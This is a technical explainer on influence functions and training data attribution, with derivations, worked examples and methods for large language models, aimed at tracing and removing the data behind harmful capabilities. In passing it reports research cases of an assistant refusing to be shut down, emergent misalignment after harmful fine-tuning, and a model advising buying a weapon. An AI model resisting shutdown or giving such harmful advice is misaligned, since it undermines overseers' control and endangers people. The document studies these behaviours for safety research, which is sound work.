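# Influence functions for attributing model behaviour to clusters of training data, and the smallest removal that suppresses a capability

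## What an influence function estimates

Training data attribution estimates how much each part of a model's training data contributed to something the model does. It applies to any model that learns from examples, from a straight line fitted to measurements to a large language model. People use it to explain single predictions, find mislabelled data and decide what to leave out of a training set. In AI safety, they usually use it to study harmful behaviour. For example, if a model gives competent advice on making a weapon, its developer would like to know which documents contributed to that ability and whether leaving out a small number of them would have prevented it.

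The direct way to find out how training documents affect a model's behaviour is to delete some of them and train the model again. But each choice of documents to delete requires a full training run, and there are far too many possible choices to test them all. Influence functions are the best-known shortcut. An influence function is a formula that estimates, from a trained model, how that model would have differed if one training example had counted for slightly less. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the formula from statistics into modern machine learning, and later work on large models builds on that paper's version.

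### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A training example, written z, is one item the model learns from: an image with its label, say, or a passage of text. The model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. Training on n examples looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

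R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Call the parameters at this minimum θ₀.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At θ₀ the gradient of the average loss is zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would reduce it, but the gradients for individual examples are generally not zero. The parameters are like a ring held by many springs, one for each example, and the ring rests where their pulls cancel. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at θ₀. It describes the curvature of the loss, which corresponds to the combined stiffness of the springs. Cutting one spring can move the ring much further in a slack direction than in a stiff one.

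Measuring influence on a behaviour also requires a target quantity φ(θ), a differentiable function of the parameters that represents the behaviour. Koh and Liang used the loss on one test example. An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect of a training example z, which is the actual change in φ after retraining the model without z.

### From a reweighted example to a predicted change

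Koh and Liang's derivation starts by adding a little extra weight ε to one example:

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original training objective. At ε = −1/n the added term cancels z's term in the average, so the minimum is the same as for a model trained without z. (The remaining sum is divided by n rather than n − 1, but a constant factor does not move the minimum.) Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the objective for a given ε, and let Δ = θ(ε) − θ₀ be their change from the original minimum θ₀.

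Since θ(ε) is a minimum, the gradient there is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Nobody can solve this directly for a complicated model, so the next step replaces both gradients with straight-line approximations around θ₀:

[∇R(θ₀) + ε ∇L(z, θ₀)] + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ₀)] Δ ≈ 0

Here ∇²L(z, θ₀) is the curvature of the one example's loss. The first term, ∇R(θ₀), is zero because θ₀ minimises R. Solving for Δ gives

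Δ ≈ −[H + ε ∇²L(z, θ₀)]⁻¹ ε ∇L(z, θ₀)

For a very small ε, the ε inside the brackets changes the answer only by an amount of order ε², so the derivation drops it:

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

Removal means ε = −1/n, and the two minus signs cancel. The predicted shift in the parameters when z goes is therefore

θ(−1/n) − θ₀ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

In words, the parameters drift in the direction in which the loss on z rises, since nothing now holds that loss down, and they drift furthest where the curvature is slack. The last step carries the shift over to the target quantity by the chain rule:

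change in φ on removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) derives the same formula from the implicit function theorem. For a strongly convex loss, the theorem guarantees that the minimum follows a single smooth path as the weight on z changes slightly. An influence function is the tangent to that path at the point where z has its full weight.

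Papers on influence functions use different sign conventions, which causes confusion. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving z more weight, which keeps the minus sign. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, define the influence score of a training example as ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L, without the minus sign, so that it gives the direction of the effect of removal, and they note the change in a footnote. With their convention, a positive score means that removing the example raises the target quantity. If that quantity is the loss on some answer, a positive score marks an example that helped the model give that answer. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, use the same sign, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. If the target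 quantity is the probability of the answer instead of its loss, every sign reverses. Someone who gets the sign wrong when looking for the data behind a harmful answer will delete the examples that made that answer less likely.

### Four numbers and their mean

A simple case has four training examples, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a model with one parameter θ that predicts θ for every example. The loss is half the squared error, L(x, θ) = ½(x − θ)², so the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H, the average second derivative, is also 1.

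Now remove the 10. Its gradient at θ = 4 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the formula predicts a shift of ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the real shift is −2. The same sum for each of the four numbers gives:

| Number removed | Gradient at θ = 4 | Predicted shift | True new mean | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.75 | 5 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.50 | 4.67 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | 4.33 | +0.33 |
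| 10 | −6 | −1.50 | 2 | −2 |

Every prediction has the right sign and the right rank, but is too small by a quarter. With extra weight ε on the 10, the exact minimum is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which differs from 4 by 6ε/(1 + ε). The influence function gives only the 6ε, without the denominator. Removing the 10 means setting ε = −¼, which makes the denominator ¾, so the true change is −1.5 divided by ¾, or −2. In the picture of the springs, removing the 10 takes away both its pull and a quarter of the stiffness that held the mean in place, and the formula includes only the loss of pull. The missing denominator comes from the ε that the derivation dropped from inside the brackets, and keeping it would have made the answer here exact.

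For this model the true shift is always n/(n − 1) times the predicted one. With four examples the factor is 1.33, and with a thousand it is 1.001. Influence functions work well when one example is removed from very many, each with a tiny share of the weight.

A second error arises when the target quantity is itself curved. Suppose we want to know how removing the 10 changes the loss on a new observation of 5. That loss rises by 4, from ½(5 − 4)² = 0.5 before removal to ½(5 − 2)² = 4.5 after it. The gradient of the target quantity at θ = 4 is −1, so the formula predicts a rise of (−1) × (−1.5) = 1.5. Even with the correct shift of −2 in the mean, the straight-line estimate would be only 2. The other half of the rise comes from the bend in the loss curve between 4 and 2. An influence score can therefore fall well short of the true change even when the model's curvature is known exactly, and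 the shortfall grows as the parameters move further.

### Roots in robust statistics

Statisticians had studied this kind of question for decades before machine learning researchers did. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimator (a rule, such as the mean, that turns data into a number). He wanted to find out which estimators a small contamination of the data could distort.

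In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) measured how far the fitted coefficients move when one data point is deleted, relative to the confidence region of the original fit. In a data set on American employment from 1947 to 1962, deleting 1951 moved the estimates to the edge of the 35% confidence region. Deleting 1956, the year the model fitted worst, moved them much less. How badly a model fits a point therefore doesn't determine how much influence the point has.

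In linear regression, Cook could calculate the exact effect of deleting a point without running the regression again. The effect equals the influence-function estimate divided by 1 − v, where v (now usually called the leverage) measures how much weight a point has in determining its own fitted value. For a simple mean, every point has v = 1/n, so with four points, dividing by ¾ gives the −2 in the example above. In a general regression, v differs from point to point. A point with unusual inputs may have v = 0.9, and then the influence-function estimate is only a tenth of the real effect. The estimates in the table are all off by the same factor, which preserves their ranking, because the example uses a mean. This does not hold for influence functions in general.

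Koh and Liang took the formula for the parameter shift from Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Earlier statistical work had mostly dealt with small data sets, where exact answers could be computed (one example Koh and Liang cite has 24 data points and 10 parameters). Neural networks have no counterpart to Cook's exact shortcut.

### The assumptions, and how neural networks break them

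The derivation requires four conditions. The loss must have second derivatives so that the Hessian exists. The average loss must be strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, so that it has one minimum and the Hessian has an inverse. Training must have reached that minimum so that the term ∇R(θ₀) is zero. Finally, the change in weight must be small enough that a straight line approximates the path of the minimum.

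Neural networks usually violate two of the method's assumptions. Their loss surfaces have flat directions and directions that curve downwards, and developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. Koh and Liang addressed the curvature problem by adding a small positive number λ, called a damping term, to the diagonal of the Hessian, which makes the matrix invertible. They also showed that, close to a minimum, the gradient left over from unfinished training adds the same constant to the estimated parameter shift whichever example is reweighted. The estimates can therefore still be used to compare examples, but not to measure the absolute size of the shift.

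Damping changes what the influence function estimates. In the four-number example, with λ = 0.5, H becomes 1.5 and the predicted shift in the mean on removing the 10 shrinks from −1.5 to −1. The damped figure estimates how far the mean would move if there were also a penalty for leaving 4. Sindlinger and colleagues credit *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* with showing that such fixes have the same effect in neural networks, where the score estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect.

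The leave-one-out effect, which is the effect of deleting one example, may be a poor target for influence functions because it is highly sensitive to chance in training. The starting parameters and the order of the data vary randomly, so two runs on identical data produce different models. An influence score could therefore disagree with a single retraining run without being wrong, or agree with it by luck.

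### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Even where the assumptions hold, computing the formula directly is impractical for large models. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, which is a trillion entries for a million parameters. With n training examples, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations.

The formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector, the gradient of the target quantity, so Koh and Liang never build H⁻¹ itself. They compute s = H⁻¹∇φ once and use it for every training example, whose score is the dot product of s with that example's gradient. To find s, they use an older result that multiplying one example's curvature matrix by any vector takes about as much computation as finding that example's gradient, and doesn't require writing the matrix down.

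Koh and Liang tried two ways of getting from such products to the inverse. Conjugate gradients, a standard method, treats s as the solution of a minimisation problem and improves it in steps that each pass over the whole training set. The second method is a stochastic recursion from Agarwal and colleagues. It starts with v = ∇φ and repeatedly replaces the current estimate with v + (I − Hⱼ) × estimate, where I is the identity matrix and Hⱼ is the curvature of one randomly drawn training example. If the curvature were the single number 0.5, the estimates would run v, 1.5v, 1.75v and on towards 2v, which is v divided by 0.5. The recursion converges only if the curvature is not too large, so the loss may need scaling down first, and Koh and Liang averaged several runs to reduce the noise. They found the recursion much faster than conjugate gradients. Models with billions of parameters need even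 coarser approximations.

### What Koh and Liang tested

Their central check compared predictions with actual leave-one-out retraining on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Using a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, they chose a test image the model had misclassified, picked the 500 training images with the largest scores, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes. The stochastic recursion was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than there were training images.

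Logistic regression satisfies the assumptions. Koh and Liang also tested a harder case, a small convolutional network whose training had not converged and whose Hessian had directions of downward curvature. With damping of 0.01, the predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.86. People usually cite this result to support using influence functions on neural networks, but the test was narrow. The network had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of the MNIST training images. After removing an image, Koh and Liang continued training for 30,000 steps from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch. This keeps the retrained model close to the original, where a local approximation is most accurate, and leaves out most of the randomness of a full retraining.

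They also tested what the inverse Hessian contributes, using a model trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, the score made every training image of a 7 look helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, and every 1 look harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s that differed so much from the test image, by the model's measure, that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7. Searching for training images that look like the test image misses these harmful 7s.

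Koh and Liang also used influence functions to explain image classifications. They trained two models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. One was a support vector machine working on raw pixels, and the other was a large pretrained image network in which they trained only the top layer. Both models classified a picture of a fish correctly. For the support vector machine, the influential training images were those with similar pixels. For the network, the most helpful images showed the distinctive features of clownfish, and some of the helpful images were of dogs. Two models can therefore give the same correct answer because of quite different training data, and the helpful data need not resemble the query.

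To test whether influence functions can detect mislabelled data, Koh and Liang (2017) flipped the labels on a random 10% of 4,147 training emails in a spam-filtering task. They then scored each email by its influence on its own loss, which approximates how badly the model would do on that email without having trained on it. Checking the highest-scoring emails first repaired the data set faster than starting with those that had the highest training loss, and much faster than checking at random.

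Another case comes closer to tracing an unwanted behaviour to its source. In a data set of about 20,000 diabetic patients, Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children under ten, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. A logistic regression trained on these data wrongly classified many children in the test set. The reason was hard to see from its coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The researchers had created the fault themselves in a simple model, and they did not go on to remove the four children and retrain.

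Han and colleagues did retrain a larger model, though only as a sanity check. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that was then standard for classifying text, on 10,000 examples. For each test prediction, they removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive scores and retrained. When the task was to judge the sentiment of a sentence, average confidence in the prediction fell by 6.00%, against 1.67% after a random removal of the same size. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it fell by 11.62%, while random removal left it almost unchanged. The scores were clearly informative, but removing a thousand examples, chosen afresh for each prediction, reduced confidence only modestly.

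Koh and Liang acknowledged that influence functions describe only local changes and depend on the model changing little. They considered it an open question how a whole subpopulation, such as all the patients from one hospital, affects a model.

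## Turning a behaviour into a quantity to attribute

The influence formula uses the gradient of a target quantity, so researchers must first express the behaviour as a smooth function of the model's parameters. For a behaviour such as "gives dangerous advice", they have to choose prompts, completions and a number to compute from them, and these choices affect which training data get the highest scores.

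Accuracy on a set of test questions doesn't work as the quantity to attribute. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and a wrong answer 0.45, and picks whichever is more likely. If a small change in the parameters moves these to 0.401 and 0.449, the model still picks the wrong answer and its accuracy stays the same. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of how language models learn grammar, that such a measure either has a gradient of zero or jumps. Where the gradient is zero, every training example would get a score of zero.

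Researchers therefore attribute a smooth substitute, usually the loss, and hope that accuracy changes with it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues knew of no earlier work showing this for generated text, so they tested it in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension, removed the documents with the highest influence scores for the loss, and fine-tuned again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

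### The loss on one completion or many

The simplest target quantity is the loss on a single completion y to a prompt x:

φ(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ)

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used this quantity without the minus sign. In one of its queries, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down and the assistant refuses. The completion can be a reference answer or the model's own output. Han and colleagues took the loss on the model's own prediction, right or wrong, to explain why the model had made it.

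A single completion has a topic, a format and a language as well as the behaviour of interest, and training data can support any of these. Averaging over m completions reduces the weight of whatever is peculiar to one of them:

φ(θ) = (1/m) [−log p(y₁ | x₁; θ) − … − log p(yₘ | xₘ; θ)]

The gradient of an average over queries is the average of their gradients, so each training example still gets one score. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that computes this average. One of its examples averages over the biosecurity questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. But averaging keeps everything the questions have in common, which may include their multiple-choice layout as well as biology.

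### The contrast between two completions

A contrast removes more of what is irrelevant. Take the sentences "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and call the correct one x⁺ and the incorrect one x⁻. The margin is the difference between their log-probabilities:

m(θ) = log p(x⁺; θ) − log p(x⁻; θ)

Training sentences about boys or injuries should make both sentences more likely by about the same amount, so they should change the margin very little.

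Sindlinger and colleagues compared ranking training data by the correct sentence's influence scores alone with ranking it by the difference between the two sentences' scores. Using the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexives such as "himself" or for words like "anymore" that normally need a negation. The two rankings were fairly similar for two other grammatical patterns and for facts. Harmful behaviours rarely come in such closely matched pairs. A dangerous answer and a refusal differ in length, vocabulary and tone, and all of these differences affect the margin.

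Dai and colleagues, whose removal experiments come later, turned the margin into a logistic margin loss:

ℓ(θ) = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The gradient of the loss −log σ(m) is −σ(−m) ∇m, where m is the margin, so each pair is weighted by σ(−m). A pair that the model gets confidently right, with a margin of 3, has a weight of 0.05. A pair that it gets slightly wrong, with a margin of −0.5, has a weight of 0.62, about thirteen times as much. Dai and colleagues average this loss over the pairs of each type, and then over the types within one grammatical phenomenon. Pairs with small or negative margins therefore dominate the target quantity. This suits a study of what helps a model learn, but it is less suitable for suppressing a capability the model has mastered, because the clearest demonstrations of that capability count least. Using the margin itself would weight all pairs equally.

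Similarly, the gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct token (a word or piece of a word). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The two gradients point the same way, but the ordinary one is 1 − p times as large, so at p = 0.99 it is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient.

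This matters for the training documents too, because a trained model often predicts with confidence the tokens that taught it a fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. In one case, the right document ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with the ordinary loss and first with the log-odds. The improvement came from changing the loss on the documents. When the answer is a single token, changing the loss on the query multiplies every score by the same number, which does not change the ranking.

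### Completions weighted by a judge

Some behaviours have no correct answer to compare against, but are easy to recognise when they occur. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. They had the misaligned model write ten completions to each question. Another language model, acting as judge, gave each completion a score r from 0 to 9 for how aligned it was. They then subtracted the mean score for that question, r̄, and used the result to weight the completion's gradient. Apart from a constant factor, this corresponds to the target quantity

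φ(θ) = Σ (r − r̄) log p(y | x; θ)

where the sum runs over all the completions to all the questions. The scores are fixed numbers, so nobody has to differentiate the judge. The approach works because a small change in the parameters smoothly changes how likely each completion is, and so smoothly changes the average score the model would get. Reinforcement learning uses the same method to train models on rewards that have no gradient.

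Suppose four completions score 8, 8, 2 and 2. Their mean is 5, so their weights are +3, +3, −3 and −3. Any part of the gradient that all four completions share, such as the part that supports writing in English or giving advice, cancels out in the weighted sum.

A question contributes nothing to the target if all its completions get the same score, which is a problem for rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers is absent from a sample of ten about 90% of the time. The target also reflects the judge's mistakes and any incidental differences between the completions the judge rates high and low.

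Attribution scores may not depend on the target, even when the target is plausible. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model during reinforcement learning, then tried to find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without a target, did more than four times better than chance. In two of three training runs, this ranking matched or beat the best method that used a target. One signal held up in all three runs, and it used a target built from the places where the behaviour occurred.

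### Shared wording

Attribution from a single query tends to return training examples that share words with it. Grosse and colleagues tested a maths problem about a girl selling clips to her friends on a model with 810 million parameters, and one of the most influential training passages was a legal text about clips that hold up an elevator car. For a second query, a refusal to be shut down, the influential passages contained words such as "continue" and "existing" but were otherwise unrelated. The matches were more abstract for a model with 52 billion parameters. The first query returned worked mathematics, and the second returned a scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

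Some of the problem remains in larger models. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model about revenge, and it recommended buying a weapon. Its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The most influential groups of training data concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. Data on criminality and conspiracy theories appeared when the researchers instead used a direction inside the model as the target.

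Part of the cause can be that a method comparing only the gradients of word embeddings (the list of numbers a model stores for each word) gives zero similarity between two texts that share no words. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that the start and end markers in every input partly solve this, because their gradients reflect the meaning of the whole text. In one example, the markers gave a similarity of 1.15 between two related sentences with no shared words, and −0.05 between two less related ones.

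Shared words are sometimes the right evidence. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well because each invented function had a unique name. But when the researchers added documents that copied the queries' format and described an irrelevant function, TRAK, a widely used gradient method, found almost none of the right documents.

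Averaged contrasts seem less prone to this bias. The sentences Dai and colleagues selected were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar in wording to the queries as random sentences, and about half as similar as sentences chosen by BM25. Their models had only about 67 million parameters, so even small models don't always produce word matching. The comparison with Grosse and colleagues is loose, however, because the two studies also differed in training data and in how they normalised scores.

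### Procedures and answers

Ruis and colleagues asked whether models answer reasoning questions by retrieving answers from their training data. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The quantity they attributed was the loss on the model's full completion, including its written reasoning. They scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against every question.

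They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The smaller model's factual questions were easier and less obscure, which probably explains its higher figure. Missing data does not fully explain the low figures for reasoning. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps but had not ranked in the top 500.

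The influential documents for slope questions often gave the formula or implemented it in code. A document's influence on one reasoning question tended to predict its influence on others of the same type, whereas most factual questions showed no such correlation. To check whether similar wording caused the correlation, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment on questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The correlation mostly disappeared, although the formatting of the steps seemed to account for some of it in the original questions.

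If a dangerous capability works like finding a slope, deleting documents that state particular dangerous answers would leave the documents that teach the method, and those probably support harmless work too. Ruis and colleagues did not test this by pretraining again without the documents. They also scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rare documents with a large influence. They think such gaps are unlikely to explain their results, because the documents they found were clearly relevant.

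### Separate queries for scoring and evaluation

Influence scores identify the training data that matter most for the chosen queries. If the same queries are then used to measure the effect of removing those data, a drop is weak evidence about the behaviour in general, since the removal may have affected only those queries. The accuracy check by Ruis and colleagues has this limitation, because it used the same 50 questions to select the data and to measure the effect of removing them.

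Dai and colleagues randomly split their sentence pairs into 5,826 for queries and 18,416 for evaluation. Both sets contained the same types of pair, so the split tests whether an effect extends to new sentences but not to new kinds of test. Paulo and colleagues found that building the target from half of their questions worked as well as using them all, though their evaluation included the half they had used. They also report that targets built from one type of question, such as everyday advice, transferred reasonably well to other types, which is better evidence that the scores capture something broader than the queries.

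### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model can do, and a disposition is something it tends to do. Giving dangerous advice requires both, since the model must have the relevant information and tend to provide it.

The loss on correct answers is a good measure of a capability. Anyone with access to the model's parameters can compute the probability it assigns to the correct answer to a biosecurity question, even if it would refuse to reply, though training it to refuse may lower that probability too. Sampled completions are a poor measure because they don't reveal the capabilities of a model that always refuses.

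Judge-scored responses to ordinary prompts are better suited to measuring a disposition. One example is the refusal to be shut down that Grosse and colleagues studied. Based on the influential passages they found, they attributed such role-playing mainly to imitation. A judge that rates only harmful intent may give a confident but useless weapon recipe the same score as one that works. Removing the data behind that score could make the model less willing to help but leave its knowledge intact for anyone who gets past the refusal. Suppressing the capability itself requires a target built from correct answers and an evaluation that still measures knowledge when the model declines to reply.

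## Computing influence scores for a large model

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take roughly 100 million terabytes, and nobody can invert a matrix of that size. Koh and Liang's recursion avoids storing the matrix, but Grosse and colleagues point out that accurate results often need thousands of steps and that the calculation must be repeated for every new query. Researchers who study language models therefore use a different matrix that requires less computation. They would need a substitute even with unlimited computing power, because the Hessian of a neural network often has no usable inverse.

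### The damped Gauss-Newton matrix

Negative curvature can reverse the sign of an influence estimate. Suppose a model predicts the product of its two parameters, a and b, and has one training example, whose correct answer is 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0.5 the prediction is 0.25, so training should raise both parameters. But the loss has a curvature of −0.25 in that direction. Dividing by this negative number reverses the estimated shift, so the influence function predicts that giving the example more weight would push the prediction further from 1.

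The usual replacement is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. It is the average over the training examples of

Jᵀ C J

where J lists how much each output changes with each parameter, and C is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error and for the usual loss of a language model, C never curves downwards, so G doesn't either. In the two-parameter example, G has a curvature of 0.5 in the direction that raises both parameters, which gives the right sign. In the direction that raises one and lowers the other, its curvature is 0.

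Dividing by that zero is impossible, so the formula still needs Koh and Liang's damping term, λ. If θₛ stands for the parameters at which training actually stopped, the score becomes

score of z = ∇φ(θₛ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ)

Without damping, inverting the curvature matrix multiplies the gradient's component along a direction with curvature 0.001 by 1,000. A damping term of λ = 0.1 reduces that factor to about 10. The value of λ therefore determines how much low-curvature directions contribute to the influence score. Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of that layer's average curvature.

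### The proximal Bregman response

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* divides the difference between this damped formula and actual retraining into five parts. Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution from continuing from the current parameters (the warm-start gap). Damping penalises movement away from those parameters (the proximity gap). If training stopped early, further training changes the model even without removing any data (the non-convergence gap). The last two parts are the errors from the linear approximation and from solving for the inverse.

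In a logistic regression, all five were small. In the neural networks, which ranged from small image classifiers to a two-layer transformer (the type of network used in language models), the first three made up most of the difference. More accurate arithmetic would not remove these three, because they arise from a mismatch between what people want to know and what the formula calculates.

The exact answer to the formula's own question is the proximal Bregman response. It starts from the trained model and looks for parameters that raise the loss on z, while keeping the outputs on all the training data close to what they were and the parameters close to θₛ. In symbols, it is the θ that minimises

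(1/n) [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on example i has moved. If y is the output at θ, yₛ the output at θₛ, t the correct answer and ℓ the loss as a function of the output, then

Dᵢ(θ) = ℓ(y, t) − ℓ(yₛ, t) − ∇ℓ(yₛ, t)ᵀ (y − yₛ)

For squared error, this is half the squared distance between the two outputs. Minimising it amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions. θₛ is therefore the minimum before z is removed, even if training stopped early.

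For example, suppose θ is being fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and training stops at θ = 3, before it reaches their mean of 4. Removing the 10 and then training to the end gives 2, a shift of −1. Training to the end without removing anything would have shifted θ by +1, so the removal itself accounts for −2. The proximal Bregman response without damping is −2.33, and the influence function's estimate of it is −1.75. Neither includes the effect of the extra training.

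For classifiers trained on MNIST, the researchers deleted 20 random training images, one at a time, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the change measured in three ways. In a network with two hidden layers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response, 0.22 with retraining from the existing parameters and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. In a 20-layer convolutional network, the correlations were 0.81, 0.02 and 0.09. Twenty deletions give only a rough estimate of each correlation, but the gap between the proximal Bregman response and either kind of retraining is large in both networks.

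The scores poorly matched the results of retraining from scratch, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to delete data before training. Grosse and colleagues judge accuracy against the proximal Bregman response and say they did not test how well it captures what happens in training. They expect it to miss large changes, such as the formation of complex circuits.

### Gradient similarity

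The cheapest method ignores curvature altogether. It replaces G with the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of two gradients:

score of z = ∇φ(θₛ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₛ)

Scoring influence by the dot product of gradients requires one gradient for the query and one for each training example. TracIn, a common variant, sums these products over several training checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters), weighting each by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

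Without the inverse curvature, the score gives too much weight to high-curvature directions, where the rest of the data tightly constrain the parameters. Examples with large gradients also tend to get extreme scores for every query. Dividing each gradient by its length fixes this, but high-curvature directions still get too much weight. When Grosse and colleagues ranked pretraining text by the plain dot product, the top passages had no noticeable relationship to the query.

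### Projected gradients

The gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the gradients of a million training examples would fill 14 petabytes. Projection methods compress each gradient g with a random matrix P that has far fewer rows than the model has parameters:

g̃ = P g

Random projection roughly preserves dot products, so similar gradients stay similar. It also makes the curvature matrix small enough to store and invert. These methods usually estimate that matrix from the average of g̃ g̃ᵀ over the training data, where g̃ is a compressed gradient. To compute the score, they multiply one of the two compressed gradients by the inverse of the matrix and take the dot product with the other.

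TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar follow this outline. TRAK takes gradients of the log-odds, then applies a correction factor that turns them back towards gradients of the ordinary loss. In LoGra, a layer's gradient for one token is the product of two much shorter vectors, which are projected separately so that the full gradient never has to be formed in memory. TrackStar, as Sindlinger et al. and Quirke et al. describe it, estimates curvature from both the training examples and the queries. It also rescales gradients using the statistics that the Adam optimiser keeps during training, and divides each gradient by its length.

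The main advantage of storing compressed gradients on disk is that they can be reused for every query. Each new query then requires only computing its own gradient and searching the stored ones. For this reason, Quirke and colleagues recommend TrackStar for large training sets.

Projection loses some detail. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) compares training examples that are correlated with a test example to ones that are not. In one experiment, the 5th percentile of true influence among correlated examples was 1.66 times the 95th percentile among uncorrelated ones. With TRAK, the ratio was 1.42 when the projection kept three quarters of the dimensions and 0.42 when it kept a tenth. With only a tenth kept, some uncorrelated examples ranked above correlated ones.

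### Kronecker-factored curvature

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps the gradients at full size and simplifies the curvature matrix G. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, so its block of G has about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries. For one token, the gradient with respect to the weights is the product of the layer's input vector, a, and the gradient with respect to its outputs, s.

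The older K-FAC method makes two assumptions. One is that different layers don't interact, which leaves a separate block for each layer. The other is that a and s are statistically independent, in which case the block factorises:

G(layer) ≈ A ⊗ S

A is the average of a aᵀ, S is the average of s sᵀ, and the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. In this layer A has 16 million entries and S has 256 million. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the method only has to invert the two smaller matrices. To estimate S, it samples tokens from the model's own predictions, because the average then matches G. Using the actual next tokens would give a less suitable matrix.

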